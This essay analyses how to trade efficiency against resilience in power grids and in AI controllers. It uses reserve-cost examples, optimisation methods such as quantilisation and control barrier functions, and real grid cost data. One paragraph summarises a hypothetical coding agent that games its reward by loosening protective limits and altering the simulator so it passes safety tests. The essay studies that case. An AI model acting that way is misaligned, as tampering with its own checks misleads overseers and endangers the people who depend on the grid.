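The main assumption to check is that attributes compete. They do not in Cox's example of the forest owl, because officials who want owls have to keep the forest. *ELLS–NSBA three-stage framework for optimal DG/SC placement and EV integration* describes a less clear-cut case, in which search programs chose where to put equipment in simulated local power networks. One standard program did about as well as the best method on ordinary operation, but its objective did not discourage clustering, and it grouped the equipment so that one line failure could disable all of it. Its resilience score was 12 to 15 percentage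 points lower in all three test networks. In one network, the best method scored well on both ordinary operation and resilience, so efficiency did not require clustering there.

One concern in the NeurIPS reviews of the paper was how far its results apply to current real-world settings, according to the conference's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020). The theorem certainly overstates the danger for a grid, since reserve can't fall below zero and the loss from a blackout is finite.

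In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would have to give a very capable AI a prohibitive amount of information to make its objective safe, because the designer has to cover a huge number of possible outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains a grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer could forbid both tricks, but others would remain. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one kind of outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. That seems too pessimistic for a grid, where a longer blackout is predictably worse than a shorter one.

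### Would a correct cost objective be enough?

To decide whether 300 MW of reserve is worth buying, the AI needs to know what it prevents. Suppose a station supplying 300 MW fails with probability *p* in any hour, and *p* is 0.0001, or about once in 14 months. With only 100 MW in reserve, the grid is 200 MW short. If the shortfall lasts an hour and costs customers $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss is $2 million. If it cascades into a regional blackout, the loss is $100 million. The expected hourly cost is the reserve bill plus *p* times the loss:

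| Result of the failure with 100 MW in reserve | Hourly cost with 100 MW | Hourly cost with 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour shortfall | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| Cascade | $11,000 | $3,000 |

If the shortfall stays local, 100 MW is better. If it cascades, 300 MW is better whenever *p* is above 0.00002, or about once in 5.7 years.

The economist's objection from the reservoir example, that efficiency correctly defined already includes resilience, applies here too. An AI that minimised total cost, including the cost of cascades, would buy the larger reserve. It would not buy the reserve where cascades were impossible, whereas a rule of "more resilience is better" would require it even there.

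The argument is right if the AI has accurate estimates of the damage a cascade would do and how likely one is. But even if cascades happen at the break-even rate, there is a 17% chance that a ten-year record contains none. At 95% confidence, ten years without a cascade are compatible with a *p* of up to 0.000034, which is well above break-even.

The problem remains even when failures are frequent, if only some of them cascade. If the station fails every 14 months, the larger reserve pays for itself when more than 18% of failures would cascade without it. The station would fail about nine times in ten years. Even if none of those failures cascaded with a 100 MW reserve, the true share could still be as high as 28%, so the record would not show that 100 MW was enough.

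The economist can reasonably reply that the uncertainty belongs in the calculation. If engineers think *p* is equally likely to be 0.00001 or 0.00005, the average is 0.00003. Holding 100 MW then costs $4,000 an hour on average, and minimising cost alone means holding 300 MW. But averaging doesn't help with a cascade that nobody put in the model, or when someone else bears the loss. A company that would pay only $10 million of the $100 million faces an hourly cost of $2,000 with the smaller reserve, so it will keep that reserve.

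People may also reject the policy with the highest average reward, even when all the probabilities and rewards are known. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) studied a model of an environment that can be either prosperous or collapsed. Cautious use of the environment yields a modest reward with no risk of collapse. Heavy use yields more but risks collapse at every step, and the collapsed state yields nothing until the environment recovers. Suppose the yearly reward is 1 for heavy use and 0.5 for cautious use, with a 5% chance of collapse each year under heavy use and a 20% chance of recovery each year after a collapse. Heavy use then averages 0.76 a year, more than cautious use, although people spend a fifth of all years in the collapsed state.

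In this example, heavy use is optimal even if the distant future counts as much as the present. Whether it is also right depends on whether good years can make up for bad ones. If a collapse means famine, most people would want a limit on how bad any year can get, and maximizing an average doesn't set one.

A complete cost objective is therefore the right starting point. The methods below mostly deal with costs and probabilities the designers don't know, or with outcomes they refuse to trade off.

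### A price or a limit

With a *weighted sum*, the designer adds a penalty for low resilience to the cost. If *R* is the reserve in megawatts and *w* the penalty per missing megawatt, the AI minimises

10*R* + *w*(300 − *R*).

At a *w* of 9, holding 100 MW scores $2,800 and holding 300 MW scores $3,000, so the AI holds 100 MW. At a *w* of 11, the scores are $3,200 and $3,000, so it holds 300 MW. The AI switches at exactly 10, the price of reserve, so a designer who sets the weight slightly too low gets no extra protection.

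The price of reserve also changes. With *w* at 12, the AI normally holds 300 MW, but if the price rises to $15, the AI cuts back to 100 MW. Reserve is likely to be expensive when spare generation is scarce, so the AI would hold less of it when the grid was already under strain. Choosing the right weight also still requires the difficult estimate of how likely a cascade is and how much it would cost.

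A *hard constraint* prevents the AI from trading resilience against cost. The AI minimises 10*R* subject to *R* ≥ 300, so it holds 300 MW whatever the price and *p* are. The designer needs to know the size of the largest failure the grid should survive, which is far easier to find out than its probability. Grid planners already work this way when they require a network to survive the loss of any one component.

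As with the reservoir's 20-day minimum, though, the AI will hold no more reserve than the constraint requires, so a failure of 350 MW would leave the grid short. If only 250 MW is available on some evening, no plan satisfies the constraint, so the designer must decide in advance what the AI should do in that case. If the constraint applies only to the daily average, the AI could hold 400 MW for 16 hours and 100 MW for the other eight. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, note that most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant, although some studies relax them into averages because those are easier to handle.

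### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

*Tail risk* can replace the average as the thing to minimise. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst few percent of cases. If *X* is the cost and the designer cares about the worst fraction 1 − *α* of hours, then

CVaR = min over *t* of { *t* + E[max(*X* − *t*, 0)]/(1 − *α*) },

where E means the average and the best *t* is the cost at which the worst cases begin. Suppose the designer chooses the worst 1% of hours. With 100 MW in reserve and a *p* of 0.0001, one in a hundred of those hours contains the $100 million cascade, so the CVaR is $1,001,000. With 300 MW it is $3,000.

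For a single rare disaster, using CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes multiplies the disaster's probability by 100. The larger reserve then becomes worthwhile if a cascade would happen more often than about once in 570 years, instead of once in 5.7 years. Multiplying the cost of a blackout by 100 would have the same effect, and the choice of 1% is about as arbitrary as the choice of that multiplier. CVaR is more useful when there are many kinds of bad outcome and nobody wants to set a weight for each.

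Its weakness is that it depends on the part of the record with the least data. Ahmad and Dobson found utilities' blackout records far too short to estimate it. An AI that learned from ten years without a cascade might put the probability of one at zero, and multiplying that estimate by a hundred would leave it unchanged.

A *worst-case* objective does without a single estimate of *p*. The designer gives a range, and the AI chooses the reserve whose highest cost within that range is lowest:

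min over *R* of max over *p* of { 10*R* + *p* × loss }.

Suppose engineers are confident that a cascade would happen between once in 23 years and once in 2.3 years, so *p* is between 0.000005 and 0.00005. The cost is between $1,500 and $6,000 an hour with 100 MW and $3,000 an hour with 300 MW, so the AI holds 300 MW.

Only the top of the range affects this choice. If the engineers had put the top at 0.000015, the worst-case cost of a 100 MW reserve would have been $2,500 and the AI would have chosen it. A cautious engineer can justify almost any reserve by raising the top of the range, and a careless one can justify too small a reserve by setting it too low. The AI buys the larger reserve even if the engineers think the top value is very unlikely. In return, the designer gets robustness to every value in the range.

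### Keeping a safe future within reach

A system can satisfy every limit now and still be certain to break one later. *Viability* addresses this by asking whether some safe course of action remains. If *K* is the set of acceptable conditions, the viable set is

Viab(*K*) = all conditions in *K* from which some sequence of actions keeps the system in *K* from then on.

The AI may take only actions that keep the system in this smaller set. Suppose that at 2 p.m. the grid has its 300 MW of reserve, but rising demand will use up 200 MW of it by 6 p.m. The only replacement is a station that takes four hours to start. An AI that checks only the present reserve would detect the shortage too late to prevent it. A viability rule makes the AI start the station at 2 p.m., because starting any later would make a shortage unavoidable.

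This comes closest to the ecologists' idea of a safety margin, since the edge of the viable set is a point of no return. It needs no estimate of *p*, but it needs a good model of how the system changes and a list of the disturbances the system has to withstand. The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the system. A grid described by ten quantities, each with 100 possible levels, has 10²⁰ combinations to check, and real grids have thousands of quantities. If the list includes a very large disturbance, the viable set may be empty.

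Engineers can avoid much of the calculation with a *control barrier function*, which *Power System CBFs* (2026) takes up for power systems. Let *h* be a measure of the safety margin. The AI may do anything that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*κh*,

so the margin may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. With *κ* at 0.5 per hour, a margin of 200 MW may fall at a rate of 100 MW an hour, and a margin of 20 MW at only 10. The AI has to slow down as it approaches the limit. Someone still has to find an *h* for which a permitted action always exists, and in a large grid that is hard.

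Staying safe isn't always enough, either. In the model by Barfuss and colleagues, cautious use never causes a collapse, but it is unacceptable if it yields less income than people need. A grid that permanently rationed electricity could be viable if *K* did not include a minimum level of service.

### Limiting how hard the AI optimises

An AI that searches less hard for the cheapest plan may never find the one that sacrifices something its designer forgot. The economist Herbert Simon described *satisficing*, in which a decision-maker looks for an acceptable option instead of the best one. If the acceptable cost is $3,500 an hour, both reserves in the example qualify, so the AI has no reason to choose one over the other. If it is $2,500, only the 100 MW plan qualifies.

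The level also affects how the AI behaves while it learns. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficing program tries rarely used actions while no action meets its level, and keeps using a satisfactory action once it finds one. On a live grid, an unrealistic level could therefore keep the AI experimenting.

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, makes the idea more precise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that a quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human operators usually do. It ranks those actions by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If people take action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantiliser takes it with probability

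*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of copying the operators. Suppose operators hold 100 MW in 10% of hours and 300 MW in the rest, and that the AI's objective counts local shortfalls but omits cascades:

| Rule | Share of hours with 100 MW | Hourly cost the AI counts | Hourly cost including cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the operators (*q* = 1) | 10% | $2,820 | $3,800 |
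| *q* = 0.5 | 20% | $2,640 | $4,600 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 100% | $1,200 | $11,000 |

The guarantee holds, since the expected loss from cascades rises from $1,000 an hour to $2,000 and then $10,000. But every reduction in *q* lowers the cost that managers can see and raises this expected loss, which they can't see. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also questions where the trusted distribution would come from. If it were based on operators who had always held 100 MW, it would pass that habit on to the controller.

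Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If the AI quantilises separately every hour with a *q* of 0.5, it can make a particular 24-hour sequence of actions up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as likely as it would be with the operators in control. Quantilising once over whole-day plans keeps the factor at 2, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution of whole-day plans.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In each, the stated objective differed from what the designer wanted. Programs that optimised the stated objective scored highly on it but did badly at the real task, where quantilisers did better. Compared with simply imitating the human demonstrations, one quantiliser did clearly better at hopping,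 but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Carey also showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how good the omitted part of the objective can be. That condition holds in the reserve example, where the omitted part is purely a loss.

How far to limit optimisation depends on the errors in the objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that harder optimisation still helps if extreme errors are rare compared with extreme real gains. If extreme errors are more common, it eventually makes the true outcome worse, because the options with the best scores are mostly those with the biggest errors. A few enormous events account for most of the cost of blackouts, which suggests that optimising too hard for an objective that omits cascades would make outcomes worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, some intermediate amount of optimisation with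 a suitable objective is better than not using the AI. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but the proof doesn't specify the right amount.

### Shocks that nobody listed

The grid could also lose 500 MW at once, which no one had thought possible. Or the voltage could surge, as it did in Spain, and generating reserve would be the wrong protection.

| Method | Reserve when the designer knows about cascades | What the designer must supply | Protection against an unlisted shock |
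|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 300 MW if *w* is above 10 | A price for resilience | Only by luck |
| Hard constraint | 300 MW | The largest failure to survive | Only what the fixed reserve happens to cover |
| Tail risk | 300 MW | The probabilities of rare losses | None if the model lacks the shock |
| Worst case | 300 MW if the range reaches above 0.00002 | A range for each uncertain quantity | None outside the range |
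| Viability | 300 MW, started in time | A model and a list of disturbances | Some, if the AI keeps several courses of action open |
| Quantilisation | Depends on *q* and the operators' habits | A record of trusted behaviour | Some, if those habits contain unwritten precautions |

The first four methods use quite different mathematics, but they all end up holding 300 MW of reserve and fall 200 MW short when 500 MW is lost. Quantilisation can do better if, for example, experienced operators hold extra reserve in stormy weather for reasons nobody wrote down, because the AI would keep some of that habit without understanding it.

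In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build caution about the unknown into the AI's beliefs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the AI must also allow for a very large loss it has never seen. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might plausibly bring that loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor if its expected reward falls below a set level. If the grid had always held 300 MW, cutting to 100 would be such a scheme, and the AI could avoid it without knowing about cascades. If the grid had held 100 MW for years without trouble, the same caution could keep it there. The results are theorems about an idealised agent, and they depend on the competence of the mentor, who may never have seen a voltage surge either.

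Other protection has to come from outside the objective. *Dynamic games for secure and resilient control system design* argues that designing a system to withstand every possible event is impractical and uneconomic, so the system must also be able to recover after its defences fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the objective at regular intervals. In their model, this guarantees improvement if the AI wastes nothing, people choose the attributes that currently matter most, and the AI changes the world slowly enough for them to respond. They also show that holding every unmentioned attribute constant prevents the damage, though they admit this is difficult without a list of those attributes.

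Combining methods is probably better for the reserve than relying on any one of them. A hard constraint can cover the largest failure engineers consider credible, and a viability check can ensure that slow stations start in time. Among the plans that meet both requirements, the AI can minimise a total cost that includes a realistic estimate of the cost of cascading failures, which gives it a reason to hold more than the minimum reserve on a risky day. Limiting how fast the AI may depart from the operators' practice would give people time to notice problems the other methods had missed.

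### What learning controllers use

Learning controllers for power grids mostly use prices and limits. Su and colleagues found that the most common approach is *Lagrangian relaxation*, a weighted sum that adjusts its own weight during training. If *J* is the AI's expected reward, *C* the amount by which it breaks a rule and *ε* the amount allowed, training looks for

min over *λ* ≥ 0 of max over policies of { *J* − *λ*(*C* − *ε*) }.

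The price *λ* rises while the AI exceeds the rule's limit and falls while it stays below it. In the reserve example, suppose the rule allows an average shortage of 20 MW. The price climbs until it passes $10, and the AI switches from holding 100 MW to holding 300 MW. The shortage is then zero, so the price falls back below $10 and the AI returns to 100 MW. It could meet the average limit by holding 100 MW in a tenth of all hours, but a cascade could start in any of those hours. Su and colleagues warn that the method can oscillate around the limit in this way and cannot guarantee strict compliance.

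Stricter designs correct the AI's choice before it takes effect. A *shield* blocks actions that break rules worked out in advance, while a *safety layer* replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Su and colleagues cite one such method that kept a local grid within its physical limits 100% of the time. These methods need an accurate description of which actions are safe, which is hardest to obtain for unusual conditions. Other researchers train the AI against deliberately bad conditions, which is a learned form of the worst-case objective. Some combine risk aversion with constraints, as in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025).

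Predicting risk can also make control faster. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a controller that reroutes power by switching connections. A neural network predicts how likely each action is to overload a line, and the controller uses these predictions to shortlist actions and favour safer ones. It balanced speed and quality well on three simulated grids, but specialised methods performed better on larger ones, where its risk predictions needed improvement. Favouring safer actions works like a weighted sum, so it depends on the network having learned about the failures that matter.

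The form of the reward can affect recovery as well. In their simulated cyberattacks, Garcés and colleagues compared four rewards and found the best resilience with one that pays the AI for reducing

*V* = *e*² + *λI*²,

where *e* is the present error, *I* the error accumulated so far and *λ* a weight. No controller was best at resilience, accuracy and computing cost together. The evidence is limited, because the simulated plant was very simple and one of the resilience scores favours a large error before the attack. This reward also pays for correcting errors once they appear. It would not make an AI buy reserve before a failure.

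Most of this work is done only in simulation. Su and colleagues found that training on real systems was rare and mostly limited to low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still lists safety constraints, the large amount of data needed for learning, and "rare but critical contingencies" among the obstacles to practical use.

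## What resilience costs in lost performance

Whichever method designers use to protect a grid's reserve, someone has to pick a number, such as the weight on a penalty or the minimum reserve to hold. To pick it sensibly, they need to know how much performance the grid would lose at each level of protection. A *trade-off curve* shows the best performance attainable at each level of resilience.

### Drawing and reading the curve

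Engineers can draw the curve by setting a minimum level of resilience, finding the cheapest plan that meets it, and repeating this for other levels. Suppose the town with the reservoir measures resilience by how much water is left at the end of an ordinary dry season, and that each day without water would cost it $2 million.

| Plan | Days' supply left | Yearly cost ($ million) | Yearly cost of each extra day's supply | Yearly chance of needing that day at which it pays for itself |
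|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5.0 | – | – |
| B | 30 | 5.1 | $10,000 | 0.5% |
| C | 45 | 5.4 | $20,000 | 1% |
| D | 60 | 6.0 | $40,000 | 2% |
| E | 75 | 7.5 | $100,000 | 5% |

If the town now spends $6.2 million a year to keep 40 days' supply of water because it pumps when electricity is most expensive, its current plan is *dominated* by Plan D, which leaves more water and costs less.

The curve bends sharply after 60 days, when the price of another day's supply jumps from $40,000 to $100,000. Stopping there is right only if the chance of needing another day is between 2% and 5% a year. If the chance is 0.7%, the town should stop at 30 days.

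Varying the weight in a weighted sum is another way to draw the curve, but it can miss good plans. Suppose three plans cost 0, 6 and 10 and provide safety margins of 0, 5 and 10. The middle plan beats the cheapest only if a unit of margin is worth more than 1.2, and at any such weight the most expensive plan is better still. So no weight selects the middle plan, even though it is the best choice for a town that can spend only 7.

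### Why the first step is often cheap

Near a smooth peak, performance falls with the square of the distance from the peak, so the loss ten steps away is a hundred times the loss one step away. A fishery under a fixed quota can therefore gain a large safety margin by giving up 1% of its maximum yield. The grid's reserve has no such peak, because the cheapest plan is to hold the minimum the rules allow. Every megawatt (MW) above that minimum, including the first, costs $10 an hour.

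Protection can also be cheap because many independent things rarely go wrong together. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim built a method on this in 2004. Suppose a plan has to satisfy Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *b*, where the *x*ⱼ are quantities the planner chooses, none of them negative, and each *a*ⱼ is an estimate that could be too low by up to *d*ⱼ. Guarding against every estimate being wrong by the full amount at once is very expensive. The planner instead picks a number Γ and requires

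Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + (the largest sum of *d*ⱼ*x*ⱼ over any Γ of the estimates) ≤ *b*.

The plan is then certain to work if no more than Γ of the estimates are too low. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of breaking the limit is at most e^(−Γ²/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of uncertain estimates.

For example, an operator might have to promise a total output in advance from 100 wind farms, each expected to produce 10 MW, give or take 2 MW. Under this method, it can promise 1,000 − 2Γ MW.

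| Γ | Promised output (MW) | Output given up | Chance of falling short, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | No guarantee |
| 20 | 960 | 4% | 13.5% |
| 30 | 940 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 920 | 8% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 800 | 20% | 0% |

Giving up 6% of output cuts the risk to about 1%, while eliminating the risk means giving up 20%. The 1% figure assumes that the wind farms' outputs vary independently. If the same weather moved all of them by the same amount, anywhere from 2 MW down to 2 MW up with equal probability, they would fall short of a promised 940 MW 35% of the time. The Iberian power plants that disconnected together at high voltage were not independent either. Response diversity therefore helps reduce how much performance a system must give up to be resilient.

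### Road networks in 40 American cities

Real systems may not be on their own trade-off curves, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017), in *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, modelled the roads of 40 US urban areas. They used census data to place people near intersections, sent commuters along the fastest routes and slowed the traffic on each road according to its load. They tuned the model to recorded delays in 20 of the areas and checked it on the other 20, where modelled and recorded delays had a correlation of 0.63. Then they cut the speed on a random 5% of road links to 1 kilometre an hour and recalculated the delays.

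Los Angeles and San Francisco have similar delays on normal days. The same disruption lengthened delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles, where traffic spread onto smaller roads, and by 56.0% in San Francisco, where it concentrated on the main highways. Virginia Beach, Providence and Jacksonville had short normal delays but jammed quickly under mild stress.

In Ganin and colleagues' data, cities with longer normal delays tended to have more hours of delay added by the disruption, with a correlation of 0.49, although they conclude that efficiency and resilience are not correlated. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a disruption that lengthened every city's delays by the same percentage would add the most hours where delays were already long. Either way, the comparison gives no sign that cities with resilient roads have slower everyday traffic as a result.

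A trade-off could still exist within each city. San Francisco depends on a small number of roads, so its trade-off curve is probably worse than that of Los Angeles however well its officials manage traffic. *Lack of Resilience in Transportation Networks* (2019) notes that resilience can come from alternative routes that are not very efficient, and a city that spends its budget on widening one highway has less to spend on such routes. The model leaves out other ways to travel. It predicted 108 hours of yearly delay per commuter in New York, where the recorded figure was 72, and Ganin and colleagues attribute the gap to public transport. They checked the model only against normal delays, so the delays added by road closures remain predictions. In the terms used for AI controllers, these added delays measure robustness to random road closures and do not cover how fast a city reopens its roads.

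### Surviving the loss of any one component

Grid operators buy much of their resilience through a rule called N-1, which requires a grid of *N* components to keep working after losing any one of them. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (2025) defines it for power lines: the flows must stay within their limits in the intact grid and also after the outage of any single line. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026) sets out the resulting problem for a controller. If *P*ᵢ is the output of generator *i*, and *c*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ describe its costs, the controller minimises

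Σ (*c*ᵢ*P*ᵢ² + *b*ᵢ*P*ᵢ)

subject to the limits on every remaining line in every case, where case 0 is the intact grid and each other case removes one line. The outputs have to be the same in all cases, because nobody knows in advance which line will fail.

Suppose a town needs 150 MW. A distant station sells power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) over two lines that can each carry 100 MW, and a local station charges $60. Without the N-1 rule, the town buys all its power from the distant station. Under the rule, it can import only 100 MW, the amount one line could carry if the other failed.

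| Policy | Imported (MW) | Local (MW) | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 150 | 0 | $3,000 |
| N-1, prepared in advance | 100 | 50 | $5,000 |
| N-1, corrected after a failure | 150 | 0, with 50 on standby | $3,500 |

The last policy works because lines overheat slowly. *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (Madavan, Dahlin and colleagues, 2025) uses limits that let a line carry an emergency load for five minutes while the operator adjusts generator output. If one line can carry 150 MW for those five minutes, and the local station can supply 50 MW before they end, the town pays only for standby, which is $10 per MW in this example. A fast and dependable controller could therefore make N-1 much cheaper, but the grid would also have to withstand the controller's failure.

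The cost of N-1 on a real grid is hard to isolate. The nearest public figure is for congestion management, in which operators pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more so that no line is overloaded. Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) puts the German cost at about €3.07 billion for 2025, or roughly €37 per resident. Reserve power plants accounted for €1.36 billion of that, including €952 million to keep them available whether or not they were used. N-1 accounts for only part of the total, because some lines would have been overloaded even with every component working. But the total excludes the cost of the spare lines that Germany built to satisfy the rule.

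In June, Bundesnetzagentur (2026) published a forecast that the yearly cost will reach €4.58 billion in 2027 and €4.87 billion in 2029. New power lines can improve the whole trade-off between resilience and performance. In the first quarter of 2026, German offshore wind farms generated 45% more than a year earlier, yet the volume of congestion measures affecting them fell by about 25%, which Bundesnetzagentur attributes partly to grid expansion. In Britain, pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain* reports that balancing the grid could cost about £8 billion a year by 2030 unless network upgrades speed up.

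Planners could require more than N-1, but the number of cases grows very fast. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 ways to lose one, 499,500 ways to lose two, and about 166 million ways to lose three. Bennis argues that preparing for every combination becomes impractical as failures get larger.

### What a lost megawatt-hour is worth

To judge whether N-1 is worth its price, planners need the *value of lost load*, the harm per megawatt-hour of unmet demand. Suppose that without protection, a line failure would black out the example town for two hours, cutting off 300 MWh of demand. At $10,000 per MWh, the loss is $3 million. Preparing in advance costs an extra $2,000 an hour, so it pays for itself only if a line fails more than once every 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks. The standby policy costs an extra $500 an hour and pays for itself if a line fails more than once every eight months.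 If the value of lost load were half as high, lines would have to fail twice as often to justify either policy.

Economists estimate the value of electricity lost in an outage in several ways, which give different results. One method divides a country's output by the electricity it uses. If 100 million MWh support $300 billion of output, the value is $3,000 per MWh. This is too high for a factory that can catch up at the weekend and too low for a laboratory that loses a year's samples. Surveys can ask households what they would pay to avoid an outage, or what compensation they would want for one, but people usually demand far more in compensation than they would pay. Spending on backup generators shows what some firms will pay, but it leaves out people who can't afford one.

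A single figure also hides how the harm varies with the length and extent of an outage. The sixteenth hour without power may do more harm than the first, because by then phone batteries are flat and food has spoiled. A neighbourhood blackout is easier to bear than a national one, because people can go elsewhere. Researchers often just assume a figure. *Electric power system security* (2025), a study of cyberattacks on grids, assumes 5,000 monetary units per MWh.

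Madavan and colleagues think that multiplying the value of lost load by the probability of each failure leaves too much risk of blackouts, since operators treat cutting customers off as a last resort. They also think that forbidding cuts in every listed failure is usually too cautious. Their alternative minimises ordinary costs plus the conditional value at risk of lost load, which is the average loss across a chosen share of the worst cases. If that share includes every case, this is the plain average, and as the share shrinks, it approaches a worst-case objective. An operator can run the method at several settings to plot the trade-off between ordinary costs and the risk of lost load. The operator still has to supply the value of lost load and the probability of each failure.

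### Free, cheap and expensive protection

When a system is run so badly that it is off its trade-off curve, it can become more resilient without losing performance. A fleet that takes 30% of the example fish stock every year catches less than one that takes 20%, and leaves fewer fish in the sea.

Falling equipment prices can also put a well-run system off its curve, as may have happened in Britain. The grid there runs at 50 hertz, and the inertia of heavy generators slows the fall in frequency when a power station fails. Batteries can now respond fast enough to replace some of that inertia. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025), from the operator of the British grid, proposed cutting the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds, a measure of the energy stored in the spinning machines. If *E* is that energy and the grid loses power Δ*P*, the frequency initially falls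 at a rate of

50 × Δ*P*/(2*E*).

The largest loss that NESO planned for is 1.8 gigawatts. If *E* is 90 after that loss, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz a second, the fastest rate NESO would accept. The failed station takes about 12 units of inertia with it, so the grid needs 102 units before the failure.

NESO estimated that the cut would save £96 million a year. It also proposed buying another 200 MW of fast response for £3.2 million, and found no tangible increase in overall risk if both changes were made. On those figures, the old policy cost more than the new one without being tangibly safer.

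Taken alone, the extra fast response is a cheap form of resilience. It costs about £1.80 per MW per hour and adds less than 2% to a yearly bill of £173 million.

*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), from the energy regulator Ofgem, reports NESO's calculation that protecting the grid against several unrelated failures at once would double its spending on the fast response service and require more capacity than the market could supply. NESO judged this poor value. Such failures cut off power to more than a million customers in August 2019. After that blackout, Energy-Storage.news' *UK battery storage firms eye post-blackout opportunities* reported industry estimates that a larger reserve would cost £50 million to £250 million a year. If the reserve prevented one such blackout every 30 years, it would cost between £1,500 and £7,500 for each customer kept connected.

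All of these judgements depend on probabilities that are hard to check. In 2024, NESO estimated that the frequency would fall to 49.2 hertz once in 29 years. In 2025 it changed this to once in 23 years, mainly because it had a new estimate of how often failures coincide. Ofgem sent the proposal back in December 2025 because NESO had not shown with numbers that it struck the right balance between cost and risk. In his independent *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) considered the set of factors mostly reasonable but the evidence too unclear to give people confidence in the level of risk. He also wanted proof that fast response works under a wide range of conditions.

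NESO answered that the lower minimum would not materially raise the risk. Ofgem has since decided to lower the standard, according to *Rising grid constraints costs*, in which a partner at the law firm Browne Jacobson criticises the decision. Energy Live News reports that Ofgem excused NESO from producing a 2026 edition because the 2025 one had taken so long.

Another reason for caution is that NESO's calculation covers only frequency. The generators that supply inertia can often regulate voltage too, and the Iberian grid failed because of voltage problems. A policy that looks dominated when planners count only one measure of resilience may not be dominated once they count the others.

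### Who pays and who gains

Since Spain's blackout, Red Eléctrica has kept more than twenty gas-fired plants on standby as extra protection. Ara's *Red Eléctrica estimates the cost of reinforcing the electrical system* (2025) put the cost at €317 million by mid-October 2025, or about €1.9 million a day. Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia (2026), says the standby arrangement will continue until approved reforms are in place and it is more certain that power plants will follow the rules. The consultancy PwC estimates that households whose suppliers passed the cost on paid about €3 more a month.

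Spain's consumer council, the CCU, objects that households are paying for a failure that no official account attributes to them. The objection is fair where plants broke the rules. Fines for poor voltage control would put some of the cost on the companies able to reduce it, and might make some of the standby unnecessary. Governments can also cover such costs with public money. The German government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für einen Zuschuss zu den Übertragungsnetzkosten*, provided €6.5 billion from a federal climate fund towards the cost of the transmission grid in 2026.

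The benefits are also uneven. A cold store full of food gains much more from a reliable grid than an empty holiday home does, yet both may pay the same charge per unit. Operators can narrow the gap by paying customers who agree to be cut off first. If a smelter agrees to this for $5 per MW per hour and reserve capacity costs $10, the operator saves money, the smelter earns income, and the cold store keeps its power.

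If competing companies share a grid, they will tend to buy too little slack for it. Suppose an extra unit of reserve costs $10 and prevents an expected loss of $4 at each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 for $10, but any company that bought the unit alone would lose $6. It would also have to charge more than its rivals, who would get the protection free. A more capable AI controller at each company would not help, because it would correctly calculate that buying the reserve would lose money. The usual answer is to make one body buy the reserve and charge everyone, as NESO does. Slack that protects only its owner, such as a hospital's generator, doesn't have this problem.

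### Too much resilience

A central buyer may err in the other direction and buy more reserve than customers would want, because it takes the blame for a blackout while they pay for the reserve. Higher bills also do harm, since some people will heat their homes less. Too much protection can also reduce service. A town that insisted on keeping 75 days' supply in its reservoir might have to ration water every summer to avoid a shortage that comes once in a generation.

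Judging by the Spanish figures, the mismatch can be large. PwC's typical household uses about 3.4 MWh a year, or roughly 6 kWh in the 16 hours that the longest cuts lasted. At €5,000 per MWh, losing that much electricity costs the household €31. The household pays €36 a year for the extra protection, which at that value is worthwhile only if it prevents a similar blackout more than once a year. If it prevents one every 20 years, the household would have to value electricity at about €116,000 per MWh for the protection to be worthwhile.

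This calculation understates the value of standby because it leaves out the wages, medical care and phone service that people lose when everyone's power fails. The risk of a blackout may also have been unusually high until Spain fixed its voltage rules. Still, the gap is so wide that one blackout would not be enough to justify permanent standby on this scale.

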